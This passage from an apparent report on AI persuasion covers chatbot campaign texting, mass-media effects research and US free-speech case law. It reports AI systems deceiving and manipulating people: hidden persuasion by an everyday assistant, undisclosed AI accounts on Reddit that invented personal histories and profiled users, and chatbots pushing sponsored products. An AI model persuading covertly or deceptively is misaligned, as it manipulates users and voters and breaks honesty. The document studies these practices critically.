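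This limits what the research on claim density can show. Packing a conversation with facts may be a good way to change minds but not the best way to get people to act. An experiment that measures only opinions could also miss much of a chatbot's value to a campaign, since mobilising supporters often matters as much as converting opponents.

The results for donations were similar. In the last part of the contest with experts, people talked to an AI or a professional canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, but they had to type, and canvassers used to talking to people may lose much of their skill in a chat window.

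About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on the second donation. This may not matter to the charity, because it keeps the first donation. A persuader who wants a single act, such as a donation, a signature or a vote tomorrow, needs the effect to last only until the person acts, while one who wants a monthly donor or a loyal party member needs it to last much longer.

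In both experiments, acting required little effort or sacrifice. Signing took a minute, and people gave away money they had only just received. Neither experiment included a leaflet or any other fixed message, so they don't show that conversation leads to more action than print would.

### What it costs to get a voter talking

Chen, Kalla and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts it. Most experiments measure acceptance and assume the message is received. Including the cost of reaching people, the researchers estimated that a campaign using chatbots would pay $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Simon gives the range in the published version as $48 to $75.

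The cost of reaching people matters a great deal. In an invented example, a campaign spends $10 on advertising for each voter it brings into a conversation with a chatbot, and the conversations raise support by 13 percentage points. A hundred conversations would cost $1,000 and win 13 supporters, at about $77 each. If reaching each voter cost $20, each supporter would cost twice as much, even if the chatbot itself was free. If reaching each voter cost $10 but only 57% of the effect remained five weeks later, the campaign would have paid about $135 for each remaining supporter. The effects of advertising fade too, so fading doesn't favour either method.

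The estimate may already be partly out of date because it rests on experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, done before newer models outperformed campaign videos. Better models would lower the cost of each persuaded voter but wouldn't make more people answer. Chen, Kalla and colleagues also stress that campaigns can expand their traditional methods much more easily than they can find more people to talk to a chatbot.

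In the 2026 American midterms, a growing number of campaigns used chatbots to text voters about their concerns and, in some cases, to try to change their minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who described himself as "personally pretty against AI". A person usually writes the first text and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Convos, which sells the service, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and about 50 in the first half of 2026.

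Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used Convos to text more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 of them replied, or about 0.9%, according to the group's figures in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Another firm, Vector Political, told NPR that 5–10% of people respond to its texts, but it also reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, which is about 1%. The two rates may differ because many replies are only requests to stop, or because the firm sends several texts to each person.

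Taylor won easily, and nobody measured how much the chatbot contributed. A generous guess is about 2,100 votes, or two for every thousand people who received a text. This assumes that the 10,000 people who replied shifted by 21 percentage points, as people did in Velez and colleagues' overt conversation.

Hidden persuasion looks less weak beside that figure. Its estimated effect on support was one percentage point, or ten people in every thousand, among everyone who had the assistant, because the assistant already had their attention. The comparison is rough, since the true effect could be zero and the users were paid to keep talking. But it suggests that a weak persuader with a large audience could have a larger total effect than a strong one that hardly anyone answers. Only the company that runs a popular assistant has that audience, so the two methods would give power to different groups.

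A telephone call might be harder to ignore than a text. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, a team led by Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, had AI agents phone about 4,300 Americans and argue with them about government spending on defence or on aid to the poor. The calls lasted two to three minutes and moved people towards the AI's side on average, according to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the team's summary, reports that the agents used the same instructions but spoke with either a male or a female voice, which made no difference to their persuasiveness overall.

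Chatbots can therefore persuade people by voice as well as in writing. But the team recruited its participants through a survey platform (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*), and they knew beforehand that they would be dealing with an AI. A voter who gets such a call unexpectedly can hang up within seconds, and no experiment has yet measured how many would. After the midterms, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still listed the technology's effectiveness among the fundamental open questions.

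### The experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the problem of paid participants by running AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling its users about the experiment. The accounts ran for several months from late 2024. The researchers counted the marks that users award to comments that have changed their minds, and by this measure the AI accounts were more persuasive than nearly all of the forum's human users.

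The results are hard to use as evidence. People award marks publicly, and a mark doesn't measure how much someone's opinion changed, so it may reflect politeness as much as a new opinion. The researchers compared their accounts with whoever happened to be commenting, rather than with a randomly assigned group of human persuaders, and they didn't check whether anyone's new view lasted.

The ethical failings were more serious. Nobody had agreed to take part, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Some of the AI comments used invented personal histories, including that of a rape victim, to make their arguments more convincing. For some replies, the researchers first used a model to infer the user's age, gender and politics from old posts. When the forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025, users were furious, and the researchers decided not to publish their paper.

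By contrast, participants in the study by Velez and colleagues knew they were in a study and might come across persuasive information. This may have put some of them on their guard and made the hidden arguments less effective. Researchers usually have to give a warning like this to study hidden persuasion honestly, so it is hard to measure its effect on people who suspect nothing.

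## Whether findings about mass media apply to chatbots

Researchers who study broadcasting and election campaigns have long known that persuasion appears to have a larger effect on survey answers than on votes. People who doubt that AI will sway elections often cite this research. But it covers media with very different effects, from a single leaflet to a news channel that people watch for hours a day, so whether the findings apply to chatbots depends on which of these media a chatbot resembles.

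### From powerful propaganda to limited effects

Between the world wars, many people feared that radio and film could put the same idea into millions of heads at once. Later writers called this view the "hypodermic needle" theory, because it assumed audiences took in a message as passively as a patient takes an injection.

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues at Columbia University studied how people made up their minds by interviewing the same voters repeatedly during the presidential campaigns of 1940, in Sandusky, Ohio, and 1948, in Elmira, New York. His collaborator Elihu Katz, in *Communications Research Since Lazarsfeld* (1987), describes the result as a model of limited effects, in which the mass media seldom change people's opinions or votes in the short run. People choose what to pay attention to, interpret it in their own way and forget much of it. They also talk to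 family and friends, who give them information and pressure them to conform.

Lazarsfeld's group proposed that the media reach most people through conversations with other people. In this **two-step flow**, ideas pass from radio and print to "opinion leaders", who follow the news closely, and from them to people who follow it less. Katz reviewed the later research in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) and concluded that it largely supported the idea but also refined it.

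The belief that talking persuades better than broadcasting is about 80 years old. According to *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge*, a history of this research, Lazarsfeld and his colleagues held that media campaigns tend to fail on their own and that face-to-face persuasion is much more effective. The researchers first hoped to use these findings for social progress but soon applied them to psychological warfare.

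A chatbot combines the two steps, since it can both deliver a campaign's message and discuss it. A friend who passes on a news story may disagree with it, leave parts out or make fun of it. Katz calls opinion leaders active gatekeepers and points out that advertisers and politicians find them much harder to reach than the media. A chatbot's operator, by contrast, can write its instructions. But a chatbot can't exert the same social pressure as a friend, because people don't have to face it socially after voting the other way.

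Some critics thought Lazarsfeld's followers had exaggerated how much people once feared propaganda, and so made ordinary resistance to it look like a discovery. Others objected that changed votes were the wrong measure of media influence. Research on agenda-setting suggests that the media influence which issues people think about, so that they judge a president by his drug policy, say, rather than his foreign policy. Katz notes that such influence may get past people's defences because it looks like information rather than persuasion. The sociologist Todd Gitlin went further and argued that the media's real power lay in preventing change, which a study of changed minds can't detect.

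### What campaigns achieve

Field experiments have since measured the effects of campaigns more precisely. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertisements, and added nine new ones. The table shows how many percentage points campaigns gained among the people they reached in the earlier experiments.

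| Type of contest and contact | Average effect | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 points | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

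An effect of 0.13 points means that contact close to a general election persuades about one voter in 800. Earlier contact seems to work at first, though that estimate is uncertain, and the gain disappears before election day. Rival campaigns cancelling each other out, as some people expect rival chatbots to do, can't explain these results. Campaigns don't know which voters the researchers have assigned to receive a rival's message, so they can't respond to those voters alone.

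Lack of attention doesn't explain the results either. In the nine new experiments, canvassers from Working America talked to voters on their doorsteps, asked each one which issue was most urgent, and then explained the candidates' records on it. This is a simple form of adaptive persuasion by a human, and on average it had no effect on whom people voted for. Voters weren't tired of canvassers, since the vast majority had received no other persuasive visit.

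Kalla and Broockman think the main obstacle to persuasion is the party label. In a general election, most voters already agree with their party on the issues they care about. By the last weeks, they have also heard nearly all the information they are willing to absorb. Voters in a primary or ballot measure have no party label to rely on, so campaigns can persuade them more easily.

This matters for chatbots because most experiments with them have tested persuasion about policies rather than candidates. A vote on a congestion charge is more like a ballot measure than a presidential election, and even mail can change votes on ballot measures. The large effects of chatbots on policy opinions are therefore less surprising than they seem when compared with the figure of one voter in 800. They also don't show that a chatbot could do much better than a canvasser in the last weeks of a presidential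 campaign.

Advertisements show the same pattern. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 Americans. In most weeks between March and November, they randomly assigned people to watch campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. On average, the campaign advertisements moved people's ratings of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or a little over one point on a scale from 0 to 100. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

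These people were taking part in a survey, and over 90% of those who had watched a campaign advertisement remembered it. So advertisements for presidential candidates do little even when people watch them. But in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a video of similar length raised support for a policy on college fees by 13.5 points. The studies used different measures and participants, but the gap between the two videos' effects is still nearly twice the chatbots' advantage over the college fees video. The topic may matter more than whether the persuader can answer people.

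Coppock and colleagues also tested the popular idea that small average effects hide large effects on particular people. The effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attacks and positive messages, and in closely fought states and safe ones. This fits the weak results from tailoring chatbots' arguments.

The same seems to hold outside surveys. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field experiment with advertisements that were displayed more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* describes research on television advertising from 2000 to 2018 that found significantly larger, though still small, effects in less prominent races, such as those for the House of Representatives. If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information, they too should have the most influence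 in races that voters know least about.

### What a slanted news channel achieves

Someone may watch the same news channel for years, far longer than an advertisement lasts. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan studied what happened when Fox News, a conservative channel, entered the American cable market in October 1996. By November 2000, cable companies had added it in 20% of towns. Which towns got it early depended largely on the companies' deals and technical limits, so the researchers could treat its spread almost as an experiment.

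"The Fox News Effect" (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared election results in 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News. Those towns had not been moving towards the Republicans before the channel existed. Nationally, the effect was about 200,000 votes, which was probably enough to decide the close 2000 election.

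An effect of half a point looks as small as an advertisement's partly because it is an average over everyone in the town, including people who never watched. Suppose Fox News arrives in a town of 1,000 voters and wins the Republicans five votes. If 100 people who weren't already Republicans watched it, it persuaded 5% of them. If only 30 watched it enough to be influenced, it persuaded 17%. DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimates also depend on how the audience is defined. They estimate that the channel persuaded 3–8% of its non-Republican viewers if the audience includes everyone who recalled watching in the past week, and 11–28% if it includes only people who watched for at least half an hour at a time.

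Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) confirmed the approximate size of the effect in 2000 and found that it grew over the next eight years, as the channel became more conservative and gained viewers. According to Good Authority, an early version of their study put the effect at more than 3.5 points in 2004 and more than 6 in 2008. The finding that media effects are limited may therefore apply better to individual messages than to a source people use every day.

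Most people choose their news channel, so it is hard to tell whether Fox News makes its viewers conservative or conservatives choose to watch Fox News. Broockman and Kalla, in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, got around this by paying some regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN. According to *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022), the researchers found 763 people, most of them strongly conservative, who watched an average of 14 hours of Fox News a week. They offered about 40% of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN instead in September 2020, and used weekly quizzes to check that they did.

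The paid group watched CNN for an average of 5.8 hours a week, or more than 20 hours in all. They became more supportive of voting by mail, more critical of then-President Donald Trump, and more likely to agree that Fox News would not report his mistakes. But they remained conservative, and their views on policing, climate change and race hardly changed.

The two channels had covered different facts. Fox News said almost nothing about infection rates being higher in the United States than in other countries, for example, while CNN concentrated on the severity of the pandemic. The viewers learned from CNN but didn't come to like it any better. Two months later, almost all of them had gone back to their old viewing habits and opinions.

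A chatbot can also give people facts that their usual sources leave out, which may explain why it can change minds within minutes. Its effects fade over the following weeks, which also resembles what happened to the Fox News viewers. But if the chatbot itself became someone's usual source, its influence might not fade, because that person would hear its version of events again the next day.

Gitlin's concern about what people never hear also applies to chatbots. Unlike a television viewer, a chatbot's user can ask what was left out, but she first has to suspect that something is missing.

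### Canvassers who listen

Some human conversations have had lasting effects. In 2016, Broockman and Kalla published an experiment in which canvassers in Miami talked to voters about discrimination against transgender people. The canvassers asked people to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider what that had in common with the experience of transgender people. Campaigners call this method **deep canvassing**. The conversations lasted about ten minutes and, compared with conversations about recycling, reduced prejudice for at least three months.

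Their later experiments, published in 2020, involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters and helped show which part of the method worked. When canvassers only gave arguments in favour of unauthorised immigrants, they had no effect. When they also listened without judging and exchanged personal stories with the voter, attitudes improved for at least four months. The improvement was about 0.08 standard deviations. If answers varied as much as in the eight-week experiment with a persuasive assistant, that would be about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This is close to GPT-4o's remaining effect a month after its British conversations.

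Kalla, Levine and Broockman ran a field experiment on personalised "moral reframing", in which canvassers worked out what a person cared about morally and argued in those terms. A campaign that has a chatbot do this is automating a technique that people already use.

The results from human persuaders don't fully apply to chatbots, however. Stories and listening made deep canvassing work, while chatbots in the British study did better with facts than with moral reframing or listening. This may be because the subjects differ. Deep canvassing tries to reduce prejudice against a group of people, and facts may do little to change how someone feels about them. A persuader has more to explain when the subject is a policy, such as facial recognition. A personal story may also mean less from a chatbot, which has no personal experiences to share.

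### Why media effects are small

Several explanations for the weakness of mass persuasion could also apply to chatbots.

People choose what they watch and read, but even openly partisan sources reach many people who might change their minds. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective Exposure and Echo Chambers in Partisan Television Consumption*, found that about one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month. Few viewers who share a channel's politics also watch the other side, but weak partisans, independents and supporters of the other party together make up more than half of these channels' audiences.

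Chatbots could reach more of them, because people mostly choose an assistant for help with work or everyday questions, not for its politics. But the user also chooses the subject, so agenda-setting is harder for a chatbot than for a newspaper editor. A news channel can open every programme with immigration, whereas the assistant in the eight-week experiment seldom had a chance to raise its subject.

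People also pay little attention to most political messages. A chatbot has an advantage here, since someone who is typing replies must be following the argument to some extent. Attention makes persuasion possible, but it doesn't overcome party loyalty. Working America's canvassers had voters' attention, as did the advertisements shown in surveys, and neither moved votes much in a presidential race.

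Hearing the other side also limits persuasion. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News had less effect in towns where cable offered more channels. A conversation with a chatbot is usually one-sided, so experiments that measure opinions straight afterwards do so before people have heard a reply. A voter whom a chatbot has persuaded to support the congestion charge may change her mind back when she hears the arguments against it the next day. But if she takes those arguments to the same chatbot, it can answer them.

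### When people think a chatbot is biased

People distrust media that they associate with the other party. Peterson and Kagalwala, in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, found that Americans were hostile to outlets they rarely encountered, and argue that this hostility rests partly on inaccurate stereotypes. Chatbots have largely escaped partisan reputations, but that may be changing. Donald Trump has called AI "woke" and issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, while prominent Democrats have warned that these systems reproduce prejudices in their training data.

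In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether accusations of bias make a chatbot less persuasive. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to be truthful, then tried to change each person's mind in a three-round conversation.

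Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data was slanted against their party. A stronger version of this warning added facts about Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. Democrats read about his donation to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw a photograph of him with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. Another group read only a general caution that AI systems may be biased, and a comparison group read nothing.

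| What people read beforehand | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 points | (baseline) |
| Warning that ChatGPT is biased against their party | 0.93 | 23% |
| Stronger warning, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The stronger warning also made complete changes of mind less common. Among people who had firmly held a mistaken belief, 34.4% of those who had read no warning abandoned it after the conversation, compared with 22.1% of those who had read the stronger warning. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion more than the general caution did, so a standard notice that a chatbot may be biased is unlikely to protect people as well as the suspicion that it favours their opponents.

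The true reduction may be somewhat larger than 28%. Everyone in the experiment talked to ChatGPT, so we don't know how far opinions would have shifted without a conversation. People took part only if they had at least moderately agreed with a mistaken belief, and some would probably have agreed less when asked again. If that accounts for 0.2 points of the shift in every group, the conversation moved people by 1.0 point without a warning and by 0.66 with the stronger one, a reduction of about a third.

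Even so, most of the chatbot's effect remained. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, which gave the chatbot more objections to answer. Fox News viewers likewise learned from CNN without coming to trust it. Distrust seems to weaken persuasion by information without preventing it, at least once people are listening.

Perceived bias may matter more for whether people listen at all. The stronger warning also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. Outside an experiment, people who think a chatbot favours the other party can switch to one they believe is on their side, much as conservatives switched to Fox News. DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest that perceived bias could influence which models people turn to. If that happened, each chatbot would talk mainly to people who already agreed with it. It would win over fewer opponents but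 might strengthen its users' existing views, as Lazarsfeld's successors would expect.

### Advertising, canvassing or a trusted adviser

Advertising is a poor precedent for chatbots. A political advertisement makes one brief point to people who didn't ask to see it, while a chatbot can keep supplying information for as long as someone wants to continue. The comparison works better when a chatbot mentions a sponsored product or makes a passing political remark in an answer about something else.

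Canvassing is the best precedent for a chatbot that a campaign uses to contact voters. Both can answer objections, and both depend on the voter being willing to talk. The evidence from canvassing suggests that such a chatbot will do little to change votes for president in the last weeks of a campaign, but could do more on a local ballot measure or in a primary. Kalla and Broockman describe campaigns that did persuade voters near a general election, after spending heavily to identify people whose views conflicted with their party's. Chatbots make it cheaper to find these people because they can ask voters what they think, although the campaign would learn nothing about those who don't reply.

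An assistant that people use every day is more like an adviser they trust for reasons unrelated to politics. Research on opinion leaders suggests that such advisers matter, but it mostly concerns advisers who form their own opinions and know the people they advise. Fox News is a better guide to the effects of central control, since one company can slant what millions of people hear. But it discusses politics all day, to viewers who tune in for politics. An assistant would probably have less influence than Fox News as long as people seldom ask it about politics, but could have more if it became their main source of news.

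A natural experiment could test whether findings about mass media apply to chatbots. DellaVigna and Kaplan could measure the influence of Fox News because cable companies added it in some towns years before others. If phone companies installed different assistants in different regions, for reasons unrelated to politics, researchers could compare how votes changed in each region. They would also need saved records of how each assistant answered political questions at the time.

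## Whether free-speech arguments apply to adaptive AI

A government that wants to restrict persuasive chatbots has to answer the old argument that people should be free to hear everything and that the best reply to a bad argument is a better one. Judges and philosophers developed it largely for speeches, pamphlets and newspapers, which opponents can hear or read and then answer. American judges have also applied it to salespeople, petitioners and video games, and those cases are the best guide to how it might apply to chatbots.

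### The remedy of more speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from restricting freedom of speech. In 1927, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Anita Whitney, who had helped organise a communist party in California. Justice Louis Brandeis agreed with the result but wrote in a separate opinion, reproduced in Milestone Documents' *Whitney v. California*, that if there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence". This passage gave rise to the counterspeech doctrine. According to the National Constitution Center, the Court adopted Brandeis's approach in 1969, when it ruled that governments generally may not restrict speech unless it is meant to cause immediate lawless action and likely to do so.

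Brandeis's remedy works only if there is time for discussion before the harm occurs, and if opponents know what people heard and can reach them with a reply. A private conversation with a chatbot seems to offer neither the time nor the chance to reply.

Brandeis was concerned with how much time there is before the harm, so the fact that a chatbot answers within seconds is less of a problem than it seems. A chatbot that campaigns usually leaves time for a reply, except in the last days before a vote. A voter who hears a false claim in March has weeks to find out the truth before she votes in May. A chatbot that sells things often leaves no time, because a shopper may hear the claim, believe it and pay within the same ten minutes.

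The bigger problem is that opponents can't see the conversation, so they don't know what to rebut. Costello and colleagues' rebuttals undid the effect of a deceptive chatbot, but only because the researchers knew what the chatbot had claimed.

Another argument for free speech doesn't depend on these conditions. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1945 that "every person must be his own watchman for truth", because the country's founders trusted no government to separate the true from the false. An appeals court repeated those words in the case that became the U.S. Supreme Court's *Meyer v. Grant* (1988). A government can't judge the honesty of a private conversation without reading it, which gives people more reason to distrust the government. Someone can therefore accept that counterspeech works badly against chatbots and still oppose letting officials decide what chatbots may tell voters.

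### Lawyers at the bedside and letters in the post

The Supreme Court has compared conversation with print most directly in cases about professionals looking for clients. In *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona* (1977), it ruled that states couldn't ban lawyers from truthfully advertising routine services. A year later, in *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Assn* (1978), it considered whether the same protection covered a lawyer who solicited clients in person.

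The lawyer, Ohralik, heard about a car accident and visited the 18-year-old driver in hospital, where she was in traction, and offered to represent her. He then went uninvited to the home of her passenger, also 18, with a hidden tape recorder. He told her that she might recover up to $12,500 and got her to say "O.K." to paying him a third of it. Both women later tried to dismiss him. He sued the driver and received a third of her insurance money. Ohio suspended him indefinitely from practising law.

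The Court rejected Ohralik's argument that he had only told the women what an advertisement would have told them. It reasoned that an advertisement leaves readers free to act on it or not, but a lawyer at the bedside can demand an immediate answer, before his listener has compared him with other lawyers or talked to her family. The Court quoted Brandeis's view that good advice is the proper remedy for bad, but called that view "of little value" where there is no chance to apply any remedy. There are also usually no other witnesses to such a conversation, so the state would struggle to prove what the lawyer had said. For these reasons, Ohio could punish Ohralik without proving that he had harmed either woman.

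In 1985 a Kentucky lawyer named Shapero sought permission to send letters to people facing foreclosure suits, a form of microtargeting. Kentucky's authorities refused, and its bar association called the case "Ohralik in writing", referring to an earlier ruling on in-person solicitation. In *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority replied that "the mode of communication makes all the difference", since people can put a letter in a drawer. The Court also ruled that a state can't ban speech just because sending it only to those who need it makes it more efficient.

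The majority did see a danger in letters that are personalised as well as targeted, because a reader may overestimate how much the lawyer knows about her case. But it preferred milder remedies to a ban, such as requiring lawyers to file their letters with a state agency, prove the facts in them, or label them as advertisements. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented with two colleagues, thought intimidated readers would find a seemingly personal letter hard to ignore. She added that other lawyers would rarely see such letters, so concern for reputation would do less to restrain the senders. In 1995 the Court allowed Florida to make lawyers wait 30 days before writing to accident victims, so its protection of targeted letters has limits.

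Conversation alone presumably does not justify banning professionals from soliciting clients in person, since the U.S. Supreme Court rejected such a ban for accountants by eight votes to one in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993). Florida had barred Scott Fane, an accountant, from finding clients by phoning business executives and arranging to meet them. The Court pointed out that conversation lets buyers judge the seller, ask how a service compares with its rivals and negotiate terms. Fane's clients were experienced, met him in their own offices and could hang up. Florida also had no studies, or even anecdotes, showing that such calls did any harm, and the Court refused to accept speculation instead.

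Ohralik and Fane could both answer objections, but the Court let the state punish Ohralik and protected Fane. Adaptive persuasion alone was therefore not enough to justify a ban. The outcome depended on the combination of a trained persuader, a vulnerable listener, pressure to decide and the lack of any record.

### A chatbot that sells

The table compares those cases with a chatbot that sells things.

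| | Lawyer at the bedside | Targeted letter | Accountant's call | Selling chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes contact | Lawyer | Lawyer | Accountant | Often the customer |
| Can it answer objections? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure to decide at once | High | Low | Low | Depends on its instructions |
| How easily can the person leave? | With difficulty | Easily | Easily | Easily |
| Record of what was said | Usually none | The letter | Usually none | Complete, but the company holds it |
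| Could the state ban it? | Yes | No | Not for business clients | Undecided |

An ordinary shopping assistant looks more like the accountant than the lawyer. In *Ohralik*, the Court distinguished people whom a lawyer approaches from people who seek a lawyer out, because those who seek one out choose when to do it and can talk to their families first. Customers also choose when to open a shopping assistant. But they may think it is an adviser and learn only later, if at all, that it was selling for a sponsor.

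A chatbot that contacted a widow on the day of her husband's funeral to sell her an investment would look more like the lawyer. It would be a skilled persuader approaching someone in distress, although it would have no physical presence and she could close the window. In her *Edenfield* dissent, O'Connor argued that professionals can overawe people through expertise as well as through training in persuasion. That is another reason to worry about trusted assistants, because many people treat chatbots as experts.

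The problem of proof is much smaller with chatbots. Software can store every word, so a state could require companies to keep transcripts and produce them when a customer complains. This would remove one of the Court's two main reasons for allowing Ohio's ban and make a ban on selling by chatbot harder to defend.

The Court's test for advertising requires a state that restricts truthful, lawful commercial speech to have a substantial reason, and to show that the restriction directly serves that reason and is reasonably proportionate to it. Florida failed because it had no evidence. A state that wanted to regulate selling chatbots could cite the experiment in which shoppers chose sponsored products far more often when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them. This is better evidence than Florida had, but the state would still need to show that the chatbot had misled people or left them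 with worse products, because a larger share of sales is not in itself a harm.

A cooling-off period would restrict speech less. In *Ohralik*, the Court noted that the Federal Trade Commission had already acted against abuses in door-to-door selling. The commission's rule lets many customers cancel such a purchase within three business days. The salesperson can still say the same things, but the buyer gets time to reflect and ask other people. A similar rule for purchases made during chatbot conversations would give buyers the time that Brandeis's remedy requires. It would help only if buyers changed their minds within days, and most follow-up studies of AI persuasion have measured its effects after weeks or months.

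### A chatbot that campaigns

Political conversation gets much more protection. In the 1980s, campaigners for a public vote on deregulating Colorado's trucking industry had six months to collect 46,737 signatures, but state law made it a felony to pay people to collect them. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law in *Meyer*. It described petitioning as "interactive communication concerning political change", which the First Amendment protects most strongly.

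The petitioners clearly used adaptive persuasion. One campaigner, Paul Grant, testified that he would stop people in the street and explain the proposal. "If they hesitate, you try to come up with additional arguments," he said. The Court treated his account as an example of advocacy it should protect.

Colorado also argued that the campaigners could spread their message by other means. The Court replied that they had a right to use direct conversation because it was the most effective means. A state that banned campaign chatbots would therefore gain little by pointing out that campaigns could still print leaflets. It also could not easily argue that chatbots persuade people too well, since the appeals court in the Colorado case had rejected the idea of protecting the public from petitioners who "might be too persuasive".

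Unlike Colorado's law, which reduced the number of people who could speak for a cause, a ban on chatbots would leave a campaign free to hire as many canvassers as it could afford. But a ban on printing presses would also leave everyone free to talk, and few people would deny that it restricted speech.

The same software could therefore face different rules depending on its use. A state might be able to limit how a chatbot sells parking permits but not how it argues about the congestion charge. The Court drew a similar line in a separate case decided the same day as *Ohralik*, ruling that states generally can't punish lawyers for soliciting clients for a political cause without proving actual wrongdoing. Appeals for charity are closer to politics than to commerce, because people who ask for donations usually also explain the cause. A chatbot that raises money for Save the Children would probably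 get more protection than one that sells kettles.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the claim that interaction makes a medium different. California had banned the sale of violent video games to children, partly on the ground that players take part in the violence and decide how it turns out. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the basic principles of free speech "do not vary" when a new medium appears. He noted that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had long decided how stories end, and he treated participation as a matter of degree. As The New Atlantis (2011) points out, even the justices who voted against the law disagreed about whether games differed from books in kind. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result, thought playing such a game might be a very different experience from reading.

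Games are an imperfect precedent for adaptive persuasion. A player chooses among outcomes that designers have prepared, and the designers usually don't care about her views on policies such as road pricing. A campaign's chatbot writes each reply to overcome a particular person's resistance. The petitioners in Colorado, who also won, are a closer precedent.

*Brown* may matter more for its treatment of evidence. The Court found that the measured effects of violent games on children were small and no different from those of other media, such as cartoons, which California had not restricted. A state that restricted political chatbots would face the same objection, because conversation had at most a modest advantage over fixed messages in experiments, and that advantage tended to shrink or disappear when both contained the same arguments. A judge might well ask why the state had restricted the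 chatbot but not a longer leaflet. The state would do better to rely on the privacy and scale of the conversations, because those differences don't depend on how much each conversation changes a person's mind.

The Court also refused to let legislatures create new categories of unprotected speech by weighing the speech's value against its harms. Manipulation is not an established exception, as fraud and incitement are, so a general ban on manipulative political chatbots would be hard to defend in court even if everyone agreed on what manipulation meant.

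Lies are also hard to ban. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals, which Xavier Alvarez had done at a public meeting of a water board. Four of the justices argued that people could expose such lies themselves, for instance by checking an online list of medal winners. Their argument applies better to public lies than to a different lie told to each of a million voters. A state could therefore plausibly ask the Court to limit *Alvarez*, at least for a campaign that knowingly uses a chatbot to deceive people in private.

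### Whose speech it is

Unlike lawyers and petitioners, a language model has no rights, and no person drafts its replies. Scholars disagree about whether those replies count as protected speech.

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argue that free-speech protections should generally apply to what AI produces. A model's creators may be expressing themselves through it. More importantly, its users have a right to hear its output and to use it to create their own speech. On this view, a law against certain answers restricts people's rights, even though the AI itself has no rights.

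Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also treats AI output as speech rather than conduct. At a September panel in Washington, which NetCaucus (2026) transcribed, he pointed out that Aristotle has no constitutional rights but Americans have a right to read him. He compared restrictions on AI to a tax on newspapers' ink and paper, which would restrict speech without censoring a word. He argued that companies express themselves when they decide how funny a model should be or how firmly it should correct its users. Barthold works for NetChoice, a technology trade association, but Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, largely agreed with him about users' rights.

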